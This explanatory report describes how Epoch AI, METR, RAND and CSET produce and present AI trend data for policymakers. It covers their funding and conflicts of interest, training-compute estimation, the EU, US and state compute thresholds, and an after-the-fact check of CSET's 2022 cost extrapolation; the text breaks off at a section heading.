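# How independent research organizations explain AI trends to policymakers

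## The organizations, their products and the officials who use them

Epoch AI, METR, RAND and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) are nonprofit research organizations that study artificial intelligence. They estimate how much computation goes into new AI models, track the chips and data centers behind them, test what the models can do, and present the results to people outside the industry in charts, databases, briefs and testimony. Legislators, regulators and their staff use this material because few of them could produce it themselves. None of the four is a government agency or an AI developer, but all take money or help from governments, AI companies or both.

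### Why officials look outside

McDaniel (2026) reported for NPR in *As Congress confronts AI, Senate lawmakers are shut off* that US Senate offices are allowed to use chatbots like ChatGPT but not the more advanced tools at the center of the regulatory talks. Officials who use a chatbot only for routine tasks, such as editing letters, learn little about what AI can do beyond those tasks. Much of the policy debate concerns agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves. Companies often run their strongest agents internally before anyone else sees them.

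METR gained access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for a risk assessment it published in May 2026. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents completed software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, provided that progress was easy to verify. They were significantly weaker at work that required strategic judgment or stealth. A Senate staffer would not have learned either of these things by using a chatbot.

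Congress used to have its own technical advisers in the Office of Technology Assessment, which it closed in 1995. In an opinion piece, *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI*, Moran (2026) calls for rebuilding the office.

The developers know far more than anyone else, but they have a stake in how the results look. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had greatly sped up its research, though "not yet by a factor of 2." Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compared that sentence with the private version of the report, which METR had read. The private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have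 been more informative than "less than two." Anthropic's public sentence was consistent with its own best guess, but it gave readers a firmer and more reassuring impression than the company itself had.

### The four organizations

Of these organizations, Epoch AI is the most like a statistics office. Epoch AI's *Making sense of AI* traces it to volunteers who began collecting data on machine learning models in 2021 and founded the organization after their 2022 paper on training compute found an audience. Its impact report for 2025 (Epoch AI, 2026) lists 21 full-time staff, $10.3 million raised and $5 million spent. Its basic products are databases of AI models, chips, data centers and test results. Its most quotable product is the Data Insight, a short analysis built around one graph and one takeaway, of which it published 38 in 2025. In Epoch AI's *What is Epoch?* (2025), its director, Jaime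 Sevilla, explained that Epoch AI does this work because by default a few people close to the technology hold most of the information, and policymakers get a limited and delayed view.

METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, tests AI models and spun out of another AI safety nonprofit in 2023. It had about 30 staff in April 2026, when a New York Times reporter visited for a profile that The Star ran as *How do you measure an AI boom?*. METR's best-known chart shows models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take to do it, that the model is predicted to complete at a stated success rate. METR also writes risk assessments of AI companies, and these increasingly rely on information that isn't public.

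RAND is older and much larger than the other three. The US Army Air Forces backed it as a research project in 1946, and it became an independent nonprofit in 1948, according to RAND. RAND's *Consolidated Financial Statements* report total revenue and support of $555.7 million for fiscal 2025, more than fifty times what Epoch raised in 2025. RAND studies AI alongside many other subjects, including health, education and defense. Its typical product is the policy report, but it also does classified work and runs four federally funded research and development centers, which are independent bodies that conduct studies for the US government.

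CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, opened in early 2019 to give policymakers analysis of emerging technologies and their security implications. CSET announced that a larger grant from its main funder lifted its total funding above $100 million in 2021. By mid-2022 it had more than 50 full-time staff, according to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Center for Security and Emerging Technology*. It mostly publishes data-driven reports and briefs, and it sets its agenda partly in response to policymakers' questions.

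### Who pays, and what each body promises

METR is funded mostly by donations. An early grant of about $17 million came through the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED. It was METR's share of about $38 million for joint work with RAND, according to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024). By August 2026, METR was reporting about $71 million in commitments over six months, according to AI Engineer's *AI evaluation and safety research*. Its donors include the UK's AI Security Institute, and it earns some income from a small contract with the European AI Office. METR says it has accepted no funding from AI companies, but it uses "significant free tokens" from them. Companies meter the use of their models in tokens, so these amount to free computing credits.

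METR's stated safeguards are a conflict-of-interest policy, a promise to disclose any conflict it cannot remove, and a ban on donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. The ban is stricter than an earlier rule that METR's founder, Barnes, described in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*. That rule allowed some gifts from individual employees, but not from senior decision-makers, and kept such money below half of METR's funding.

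Money is probably a smaller problem than METR's dependence on AI companies for access. METR cannot assess an unreleased model unless the company grants it access, and since October 2026 it has had what Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) calls "employee-like access." Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, its people are too close to Anthropic's, and Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. The essay quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies."

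The point about authority is hard to answer. The point about closeness is weaker than it looks, because METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold. However, outsiders cannot check the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by disclosing that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR had kept the right to disclose that redactions took place and whether its findings depended on them. That right is a safeguard, but officials reading the assessment still have to take its conclusion largely on trust.

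Epoch, by contrast, does sell work to AI companies. Google DeepMind commissioned its report "AI in 2030," which extended existing trends in compute, power and data to the end of the decade. Epoch looked for bottlenecks that might stop the growth and judged that each could probably be overcome. That conclusion suits a company investing in growth. It may well be right, and Epoch names the client, but an official who hears the conclusion secondhand, without the client's name, misses useful context. Other paying clients include OpenAI, which funded the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, xAI, investment firms, the EU AI Office and the British government.

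Epoch still relies mainly on donations, nearly all of them from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists amounts totaling roughly $50 million since 2022, of which Coefficient Giving supplied about $47.8 million, including $22.7 million in October 2026. Coefficient Giving is also the only funder in the top band, above $10 million, of CSET's *Funding Policy*. Epoch also holds semiconductor and AI stocks as part of a diversified portfolio. Epoch reasons that these stocks would gain value in the scenarios where its work matters most, but owning them also means that it profits when the industry it measures does well.

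Epoch seeks full editorial independence for any publishable work, discloses its sponsors and data agreements, does not lobby, and makes no policy recommendations. It has fallen short of these commitments at least once. Sevilla acknowledged that during the FrontierMath project, Epoch told contributors about the funder only if they asked.

CSET's corporate donors give much less than its main funder. Google.org, Google's charitable arm, gave between $1 million and $10 million, Microsoft and Scale AI gave under $200,000 each, and Nvidia gave under $15,000. CSET employees must declare outside interests, which are recorded in an internal register, and CSET may take people off a project where a conflict arises. Federal agencies supplied 92% of RAND's US contract and grant revenue in fiscal 2025, and RAND chooses its topics largely in response to requests from clients and grantmakers. In *Services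 & Impact*, RAND promises research driven by evidence, "not commercial or partisan interests." It also says it does not advocate for specific policies.

Some of the four organizations also have financial and personnel ties. METR paid Epoch to help build a software benchmark, METR and RAND shared the Audacious grant, and the researcher Ajeya Cotra is listed on METR's technical staff and, as of January 2026, on Epoch's board. Agreement between two of these organizations is therefore somewhat weaker evidence than it would be if they had no ties.

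### Reading the numbers

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. Calculating 2 × 3 + 4 × 5 takes three FLOP, two for the multiplications and one for the addition. Training a large model takes around 10^25 FLOP, or ten trillion trillion. A chip that performs a thousand trillion operations a second would need about 317 years to do that, and ten thousand such chips running together without pause would need under twelve days.

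A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Suppose it has 50 tasks, and one model solves 20 while another solves 35. The benchmark separates them clearly. A year later, two newer models solve 48 and 49. The one-task gap might be due to luck or a mistake in the answer key. The benchmark is now saturated, meaning that models solve nearly all of its tasks, so it cannot show which strong model is stronger or by how much. Saturation happens fast. METR expanded its set of tasks in January 2026, and its *Progress Report* (2026) covering the period to February already described the larger set as nearly saturated.

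A confidence interval shows how uncertain an estimate is, given the data and the statistical method. A model that solves 40 of 50 tasks scores 80%, with a standard 95% interval of about 69% to 91%. If it solves 400 of 500, the score is still 80%, but the interval narrows to about 76% to 84%. Adding more tasks of the same kind doesn't correct a poor choice of tasks. If all 500 are programming puzzles, for example, the interval applies only to programming puzzles, and readers learn very little about how well the model handles nursing or tax law.

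Many AI quantities grow exponentially, so analysts often give a doubling time, which is how long a quantity takes to double. Dividing twelve months by the doubling time gives the number of doublings in a year, and raising two to that power gives the yearly growth factor. A quantity that doubles every 7 months doubles 12 ÷ 7 ≈ 1.71 times a year, so it grows by a factor of 2^1.71, or about 3.3. One that doubles every 3.6 months doubles about 3.33 times a year, so it grows by a factor of 2^3.33, or about 10.

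| Doubling time | Growth in one year | Growth in two years |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 2-fold | 4-fold |
| 9 months | 2.5-fold | 6.3-fold |
| 7 months | 3.3-fold | 11-fold |
| 3.6 months | 10-fold | 100-fold |
| 1 month | 4,096-fold | 17 million-fold |

Halving the doubling time squares the yearly growth multiple rather than doubling it, so shortening the doubling time from 7 months to 3.6 raises growth from about 3.3 times a year to about 10 times. The last row is a real case from Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, which reported in October 2026 that spending on coding agents by OpenAI's researchers had recently been doubling about every month. No budget could grow that fast for long, so the figure can only describe a short period.

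On an ordinary axis, a quantity that keeps doubling looks almost flat for most of the chart and then rises steeply at the right-hand edge. On a logarithmic scale, equal distances mean equal multiples, so the step from 1 to 10 is as tall as the step from 10 to 100. Steady doubling then becomes a straight line, which makes a change of pace easy to spot. However, large differences can look small, since two points a finger's width apart may differ tenfold.

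### From data to citation

A figure goes through several stages before it appears in a government document, and someone makes a choice at each stage.

The organizations first choose what data to collect. Epoch uses satellite images and building permits to track data centers, and its plans for 2026 prioritized the leading developers over the rest of the field. Trends in such data describe those developers, so it would be a mistake to read them as the state of AI in an average firm.

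Companies publish only part of what analysts need, so analysts next estimate the rest, and their results depend on the unit they use. In November 2026, Epoch reported that the world's computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year, while capacity for running AI agents had grown 4.6-fold. Both figures are based on the same chip sales, but the first measures raw arithmetic and the second uses an index of how well the chips run agents.

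Anyone who fits a trend has to decide where it starts. METR's original trend line, fitted to six years of models, gave a doubling time of about 7 months. Using the same kind of data, *METR Time Horizons* estimates growth at about threefold a year before 2024 and about tenfold a year since, and forecasts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. An official who sees only the original line will plan for elevenfold growth over two years, while one who sees only the recent trend will plan for a hundredfold.

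Choosing what a chart's vertical axis should measure is harder than choosing between an ordinary and a logarithmic scale. Gregory Lewis argues in *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* that benchmark scores can rank models without showing how much better one is than another, since a small difference in score could reflect a very large difference in ability or almost none. If so, the slope of a line through such scores has no clear meaning, even when the ranking is correct. This objection applies to most test scores, but not to FLOP or dollars.

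The short text, usually a headline, comes next. In October 2026, Epoch wrote, "New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months." The summary beneath it gave the same growth as 2.5-fold a year, down from a surge in 2023. "Growth in AI computing has slowed" would have been an equally accurate headline. The wording gets looser further from the source. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) said that, according to METR, AI was getting "twice as good" roughly every seven months. METR had found that the length of the tasks AI could handle was doubling, and nearly all of those tasks were in software and AI research. It is unclear whether a model that can handle a two-hour job is twice as good as one that can handle a one-hour job.

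At a briefing or hearing, researchers must decide whether to say what policy should follow from their findings. In 2025 Epoch briefed Capitol Hill staff, the UK's AI directorate, and members of Congress at an Aspen Institute conference. Epoch does not make recommendations, but it does explain consequences. For example, it might estimate how many developers a compute threshold would cover and add that keeping that number small will require raising the threshold. Some listeners will take that as advice. CSET allows its researchers to assess which actions would serve security, and RAND makes recommendations but does not advocate.

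The last stage is citation in policy documents. A Federal Reserve note on AI competition and the International Energy Agency's report on energy and AI both drew on Epoch's work in 2025. Philip Fox notes in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* that METR's chart is a key reference for the International AI Safety Report. Whoever writes such a document, rather than the research organization, decides whether to include the date, the interval and the list of tasks with the number. Dates are easy to leave out, but they matter because a growth rate from early 2025 may no longer hold.

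## Training compute and the thresholds written into law

Some AI laws apply only to developers whose models took more than a set amount of computation to train. The EU AI Act sets this compute threshold at 10^25 FLOP, and California and New York set theirs at 10^26. Few developers publish their training compute, so outsiders have to estimate which models cross a threshold and how many will cross it next year. Epoch publishes the best-known estimates.

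### Estimating what developers do not disclose

A language model is a network of adjustable numbers called parameters. It learns from text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the network performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, to predict what comes next. Working backward to find out how each parameter should change takes about four more. That makes six operations per parameter per token, and Epoch AI's *Estimation* gives the resulting formula:

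training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on 15.6 trillion tokens. Six times 405 billion times 15.6 trillion is about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly four times the EU threshold. If a developer runs the same text through the model more than once, every pass counts. Some models use only part of their network for each token, and for these Epoch counts only the parameters in use.

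Developers that keep a model's size secret sometimes reveal what hardware they used. Epoch then works from the chips:

training compute ≈ chips × time × peak speed × utilization

Utilization is the share of their peak speed that chips reach during training. It is typically 30% to 50% in large training runs, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other. OpenAI disclosed that training iGPT-L, one version of its 2020 image model ImageGPT, took as much work as a single V100 chip does in roughly 2,500 days. A V100's peak speed is 125 trillion operations a second, so the total is 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP at an assumed utilization of 30%, or 1.35 × 10^22 at 50%. Epoch prefers the parameter formula when it has the information, because that formula doesn't require guessing utilization.

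Some companies reveal neither a model's size nor the hardware used to train it, so Epoch AI estimates the training compute from the model's benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits a curve to the scores of models whose compute is known and reads off how much compute would normally produce the model's score. It then takes the median across benchmarks. Epoch tested the method by hiding known compute figures and estimating them, and the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For the Chinese model DeepSeek-V2, the estimate was 4.6 times the true value.

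Epoch assumes that compute predicts capability when it makes a figure this way, so the figure cannot be used as evidence that it does. Epoch tells users to leave such figures out of any analysis of that question. Someone who downloads the database and plots scores against compute without reading the documentation will find a stronger relationship than the evidence supports.

Epoch labels each record with an error range, meant to contain the true value 90% of the time. "Confident" records should be right to within a factor of 3 in either direction, "likely" ones to within a factor of 10, and "speculative" ones to within a factor of about 31. The uncertainty hardly matters for Llama 3.1 405B, which would still be above 10^25 if Epoch's estimate were three times too high. It matters more for GPT-4, which Epoch's documentation gives as an example of a speculative record. Epoch's central estimate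 for GPT-4 is 2.1 × 10^25, based on secondhand reports about the chips and the length of the training run. A 31-fold range around that figure extends from about 7 × 10^23 to 6.5 × 10^26, which includes both the European and the American thresholds.

### How fast compute grows, and how many models cross the lines

The training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026. Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold a year, which over three years compounds to between 64-fold and 216-fold growth. Officials may also see a lower Epoch AI figure of 4.4-fold a year, which covers AI models of many kinds since 2010. Epoch AI attributes most of that growth to higher spending.

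GPT-4 came out in March 2023. Grok-3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, came out in February 2025, and Epoch estimates its training compute at 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP. That is 22 times GPT-4's compute after 23 months, or almost exactly fivefold growth a year, though the estimate for GPT-4 is so uncertain that the close match is partly luck.

The trend describes the largest training runs, which did not always produce the best models. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) notes that most state-of-the-art models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times GPT-4's training compute. An official who reads "fivefold a year" as the growth in compute for leading models would greatly overestimate that growth for the period.

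It is also unclear whether the largest training runs have kept growing at the same rate. Epoch's summary of its findings lists Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. If the record had kept growing fivefold a year, it would now be close to 5 × 10^27. Growth may have slowed, or companies may have carried out larger runs and disclosed too little for anyone to estimate them. The fivefold rate is an average starting in 2020, so it can't show which explanation is right.

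In mid-2025, Epoch AI counted 33 models above 10^25 FLOP. It rated its estimates for nine of these as high-precision, fourteen as low-precision and ten as speculative. For eight of the speculative ones, it gave no number, only a judgment that the model had probably exceeded the threshold, based on how capable it was and how many chips the company had. Another 22 models were probably below 10^25, but Epoch could not rule them out. A reasonable estimate is around 30 to 50 models by mid-2025. The total must be higher now, since Epoch's *Data on AI Models* reported that about two new models a month passed 10^25 FLOP during 2024.

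Far fewer models had passed 10^26 FLOP. Grok-3 was the first that Epoch identified. The mid-2025 list also put Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10^26, but that estimate was speculative, and its range started at half the threshold. Grok 4 is the third, if Claude Opus 4 is counted.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Epoch first projected the size of the largest training run from investment, chip prices and the length of runs. It then assumed that smaller runs would be spread out below the largest one much as they had been since 2010, and counted how many would exceed the threshold. A conservative scenario gave about 10 models by 2027 and an aggressive one about 80. Epoch also used its judgment, lowering its investment figures after the first version implied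 an unreasonable demand for electricity in 2030.

A regulator's own count could easily be higher than Epoch's, because Epoch projected only "notable" models and counts a model and its later refinements as one. DeepSeek's V3 and R1, for example, count once. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), a separate forecast that also uses Epoch's data, projected between 103 and 306 models above the European threshold of 10^25 by the end of 2028.

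### The thresholds

President Biden's executive order on AI, issued in October 2023, required companies to tell the government about training runs above 10^26 FLOP and to share the results of their safety tests. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025. By Epoch's estimates, the first publicly known model above the threshold was Grok-3, which came out the following month. The order could still have applied before then, because it also covered runs that companies were planning or had under way.

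The EU's threshold has gone furthest toward enforcement. *Article 51* of the EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, and classifies such a model as posing systemic risk. Its developer must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

These duties began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026 (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026). Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026) reported that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to the market and fine companies up to 3% of their global turnover or €15 million.

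A model above the European compute threshold is presumed to pose systemic risk, but its developer can contest this. According to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025), the developer has to show from the model's capabilities that it poses no systemic risk despite its compute. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. *Article 52* (European Commission) requires the Commission to publish and update a list of the models it classifies as posing systemic risk.

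California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used in any later fine-tuning. Its heaviest duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York's RAISE Act sets the same compute threshold.

| Rule | Threshold | Status |
|---|---|---|
| US executive order on AI | 10^26 FLOP | Issued October 2023, revoked January 2025 |
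| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP | Signed September 2025, in effect from January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 FLOP | Signed December 2025, start date January 2027 |

### What the drafters relied on

The legal texts don't establish whether these numbers came from Epoch's data. A connection is plausible, because Epoch had published estimates of training compute since 2022 and lawmakers had few other sources.

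The EU legislators explained their choice in *Recital 111*, one of the numbered paragraphs of reasoning that come before the articles of an EU law. *Recital 111* justifies the use of training compute by "the state of the art" when the law entered into force, and names no dataset or study. In a published Q&A, the European Commission said that the initial threshold was meant to capture the most advanced models.

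The number suited that purpose. When negotiators reached their final agreement in December 2023, companies had announced only four of the 33 models on Epoch's later list: GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo, Inflection-2 and Gemini 1.0 Ultra. A threshold of 10^25 is just below Epoch's estimate for GPT-4, so someone who had seen that estimate and wanted to cover GPT-4 and later models would have put it there. But 10^25 is also a round number, and someone with only a rough idea of GPT-4's size could have chosen it. Epoch's influence on the threshold is therefore plausible but has not been established.

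There is less evidence from the United States. The executive order cited no source for 10^26. California and New York then adopted the same figure, apparently copying the order rather than analyzing the data themselves, but the match is weak evidence of that.

Epoch's part in carrying out the European law is much better documented. After the December 2023 agreement, the Commission's Joint Research Centre began studying technical questions that the law had left open, and from September 2024 it drew on 15 outside experts. One result was *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study of the threshold that Jaime Sevilla, Epoch's director, wrote with three others. The EU AI Office, which oversees the rules, also paid for consultations with Epoch AI in 2025. Officials sought Epoch's advice on how to measure compute and when to move the threshold, but the number was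 already law by then.

Erben and colleagues acknowledged that they had little evidence to work with. Among the developers of the new reasoning models, only DeepSeek had shared details of its training, and the study drew partly on informal conversations with employees of AI companies. They added that they would probably have made different recommendations a year earlier.

A model can also be below 10^25 in Epoch's database but above it under EU law, because the two count compute differently. Epoch adds up the compute used in the main training run and in the refinement that follows. It leaves out the compute that other models use to generate synthetic training text, as Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* acknowledges. The EU counts that compute, but the Biden order did not. For most models the difference is probably small compared with the error in the estimates.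 In an extreme case, Microsoft's phi-4, generating the synthetic data took about a quarter as much compute as pre-training.

### Is compute a good proxy for capability?

Compute has practical advantages over other measures. Developers can estimate it before training begins, when there is no model to test for capabilities, and they know the figure before release. Erben and colleagues add that third parties, such as the companies that rent out the chips, could check the figure without seeing trade secrets. A high threshold also spares universities and small firms, because large amounts of compute are expensive. Epoch estimates that a training run at 10^25 FLOP costs tens of millions of dollars.

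Compute also correlates with general ability, at least among models built in similar ways. When researchers train the same design with more compute, its performance improves fairly predictably. Epoch's method can infer compute from benchmark scores to within a factor of 2.2 on average, which would not be possible if the two were only loosely related.

But Epoch does not use that method for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, because the same relationship may not hold for them. Developers create these models with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for reaching good answers. This happens in post-training, which refines the model after the main training run, called pre-training. OpenAI's o1 scored 77% on a test of graduate-level science questions, while GPT-4o, probably the model it was built on, scored 48%. On hard competition mathematics, o1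 scored 95% and GPT-4o scored 50%. The extra training probably took less than a tenth of the compute that OpenAI had spent on pre-training GPT-4o. Part of the gain came from letting o1 think for longer at run time, and run-time computation does not count toward a training threshold.

Epoch roughly estimates that reasoning techniques cut the pre-training compute needed for a given level of performance by a factor of about ten. This allowed OpenAI to release GPT-5 in August 2025 with less training compute than GPT-4.5 and still beat the older model at tasks such as coding and search. Grok 4, by contrast, was pre-trained on more data than any earlier model, but Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that assessments did not place it markedly above GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4.

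Distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one, creates a different gap. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's performance and took 3% as much compute to train. Rules that count only the small model's own training miss most of the computation behind what it can do. Tools such as code execution and web search also improve a model's performance without changing its training compute.

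Writers from Google DeepMind and Epoch made much of this case in a joint article. Google's models are subject to the EU rules, so the company has an interest in the argument that compute is a poor basis for regulation. But the article makes a weaker claim, and its main examples rely on published benchmark results that anyone can check.

Before the first reasoning models appeared, Heim and Koessler (2024) acknowledged in *Training Compute Thresholds* that compute is "only a crude proxy" for capabilities and "an even cruder proxy" for the risk of large-scale harm. They argued that thresholds are still useful as a first filter, which regulators can use to choose which models to examine and to make companies study those models' risks. In their view, regulators could also require precautions at that stage but should be able to lift any that prove unnecessary. They wanted tests of a model's capabilities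 to generally decide which safeguards it needs in the end.

This reply seems right to me as far as false alarms go.

The developer of a large but harmless model has to do some paperwork, and in Europe it can contest the classification. Missing dangerous models is the more serious problem, because a threshold that does so is of little use as a filter. The EU partly addresses this by letting the Commission designate models below the threshold. California's definition of a frontier model has no such provision, so it excludes any model trained with less than 10^26 operations, however capable.

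GPT-5 may have fallen below California's threshold even though it was one of the best models in the world at its release. Epoch's mid-2025 list put GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, and GPT-5 very likely used less. The GPT-4.5 figure is uncertain, because Epoch rated it as low-precision and later guessed that the model had cost nearly as much to train as Grok 4, which would suggest a larger run. The problem is much less pressing with a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, since Epoch judged that even o1 had probably exceeded it.

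People who agree that the European threshold is out of date can still disagree about whether to raise or lower it. The recital, which Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V* reproduces, calls for adjustments to reflect "algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency." Better algorithms let a developer reach a given capability with less compute, which is a reason to lower the threshold. But better hardware makes large runs cheaper and more common, so regulators who want to keep the number of covered models small have a reason to raise it.

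Erben and colleagues recommend that the threshold follow the frontier, using compute to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models, because improving algorithms make it increasingly hard to tie a fixed capability to a fixed amount of compute. If the threshold had grown fivefold a year since December 2023, it would now be above 10^27 FLOP. If it had instead followed the capability that 10^25 FLOP produced in 2023, Epoch's estimate of a tenfold gain from reasoning techniques alone would put it near 10^24. The higher threshold would cover a few giant training runs, while the lower one would include many smaller developers.

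Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted the threshold raised to ease the burden on local firms. The only EU developer on Epoch's list is the French company Mistral, with two models at an estimated 1.1 and 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, so a modest increase could have exempted both models. The Commission can change the threshold on its own, without reopening the law. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that, as of April 2026, the Commission had still not committed to doing so, although tens of models were expected to pass 10^25 FLOP in the following months.

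## Extending a trend line: CSET on training costs, RAND on electricity

Extrapolation means extending a past trend into the future, assuming its causes persist. Officials can hardly avoid it, because power lines and visa programs take years to set up and data cover only the past. CSET and RAND each wrote an extrapolation for policymakers, and enough time has passed to check both. In January 2022, CSET extended the growth of training compute and concluded that it would soon slow. In January 2025, RAND extended the growth of the AI chip supply and estimated how much electricity the chips would need.

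### CSET's calculation

*AI and Compute* (Lohn and Musser, 2022) started from a trend that OpenAI had published in 2018. The compute behind record-setting models had doubled about every two years before 2012 and every 3.4 months afterward, or about 11.5-fold growth a year. Lohn and Musser judged that this faster pace had roughly held up to GPT-3 in 2020. OpenAI's researchers wrote in *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* that past trends cannot show how long growth will last, though they also thought it a mistake to be confident that it would stop soon.

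Lohn and Musser converted the trend in training compute into dollars. They measured compute in petaFLOPS-days. One petaFLOPS-day is the work that a computer doing a thousand trillion operations a second completes in a day, or about 8.6 × 10^19 FLOP, and it cost about $450 at Google's advertised prices. GPT-3 took roughly 3,600 petaFLOPS-days, so training it would have cost about $1.65 million on chips running at full speed. The trend line implied a larger model by the time GPT-3 came out, using 20,000 petaFLOPS-days and costing $9.4 million. By the end of 2021, it implied a model using just over a million petaFLOPS-days and costing more than $450 million. The projected costs soon became implausibly high after that.

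| What one training run would cost if the trend continued | Date |
|---|---|
| As much as the National Ignition Facility, a US fusion laboratory ($3.5 billion) | October 2022 |
| As much as the search for the Higgs boson ($13.25 billion) | May 2023 |
| As much as a year of the Apollo program, scaled to today's economy ($450 billion) | October 2024 |
| As much as the entire US economy produces in a year | June 2026 |

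No one would spend the entire GDP of the United States on one model, so training costs had to stop following the trend before they reached that level. Lohn and Musser expected this to happen within two to three years at the latest. They thought it might have happened already, because GPT-3 and the larger models that followed it fell below the trend line.

CSET tested whether falling computing prices would change the projection. If the compute a dollar buys doubled every four years, the training cost would reach US GDP in November 2026 instead of June, or in May 2027 if it doubled every two years. Chip supply set a similar limit. By the end of 2025, training a model on the trend line would have occupied every AI chip in every cloud data center for three years, and a tenfold error in CSET's chip count would have moved that date by only a year. CSET also identified an engineering problem in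 splitting a large model across thousands of chips, which then spend much of their time passing results to each other.

The CSET paper concluded that progress would come far more from efficient algorithms and hardware, and from models built for particular applications, than from "massive increases in compute usage." Talent would therefore matter more than outspending rivals, so the paper recommended that the United States invest in AI education and admit more skilled immigrants, including through extra H-1B visas for AI researchers. It recommended that the National AI Research Resource, then a planned federal program, train researchers as well as give them computing power. It also recommended that policymakers encourage the owners of the largest models to open them to vetted researchers.

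### What happened to compute and spending

The trend did break. If training compute had kept doubling every 3.4 months, the largest model of March 2023 would have taken about 21 million petaFLOPS-days and cost nearly $10 billion to train. Epoch's estimate for GPT-4, released that month, works out to about 240,000 petaFLOPS-days, roughly 90 times less. EA Crux Project's *Compute (AI Capabilities)*, a secondary source, gives a training cost of $78 million for GPT-4 and $191 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It also cites an Epoch finding that the cost of frontier training runs has grown about 2.4-fold a year.

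But compute kept growing about fivefold a year. Grok 4 took about 1,600 times as much as GPT-3 had five years earlier. Lohn and Musser wrote that compute would keep growing, but they gave no rate. An official who read the brief in 2022 and planned for clever algorithms to largely replace scale would have been badly prepared.

Lohn and Musser varied the price of compute and the number of chips, but never the growth rate. That was reasonable for their first claim, that 11.5-fold yearly growth cannot last, because testing it means assuming that rate and seeing where it leads. But what would happen afterward depended almost entirely on the rate. Epoch AI put the doubling time since the start of the deep learning era at about six months, and agreed that growth so far ahead of improvements in chips could not continue for many years. A trend line that starts from the same $9.4 million in 2020 but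 doubles every six months reaches US GDP in 2031 instead of 2026, which would have left time for several more generations of much larger models.

Developers also overcame the engineering problem. The largest model whose setup Lohn and Musser described ran on 4,480 chips. According to Epoch AI, the Colossus data center had the equivalent of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips in September 2024 and 200,000 by February 2025.

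Chips have remained scarce. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, found that demand for computing had outpaced gains in efficiency, and that the shortage was forcing AI companies to choose between restricting customers, raising prices and cutting research (CNAS, 2026). Companies responded by spending more. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together made $413 billion of capital investments in 2025, up from $224 billion in 2024, and Quartz (2026) reported projections of $600 billion to $700 billion for 2026. The four companies are thus expected to invest more in one year than the Apollo-sized budget that was meant to show how extreme the trend had become. This money pays for data centers that run many models, so it doesn't contradict what Lohn and Musser wrote about the cost of a single model.

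The advice about visas and training is sensible whether compute grows twofold or tenfold a year. The claim that talent would matter more than outspending rivals has held up less well, since the leading companies have spent heavily on chips and still don't have enough.

### Who used the CSET brief

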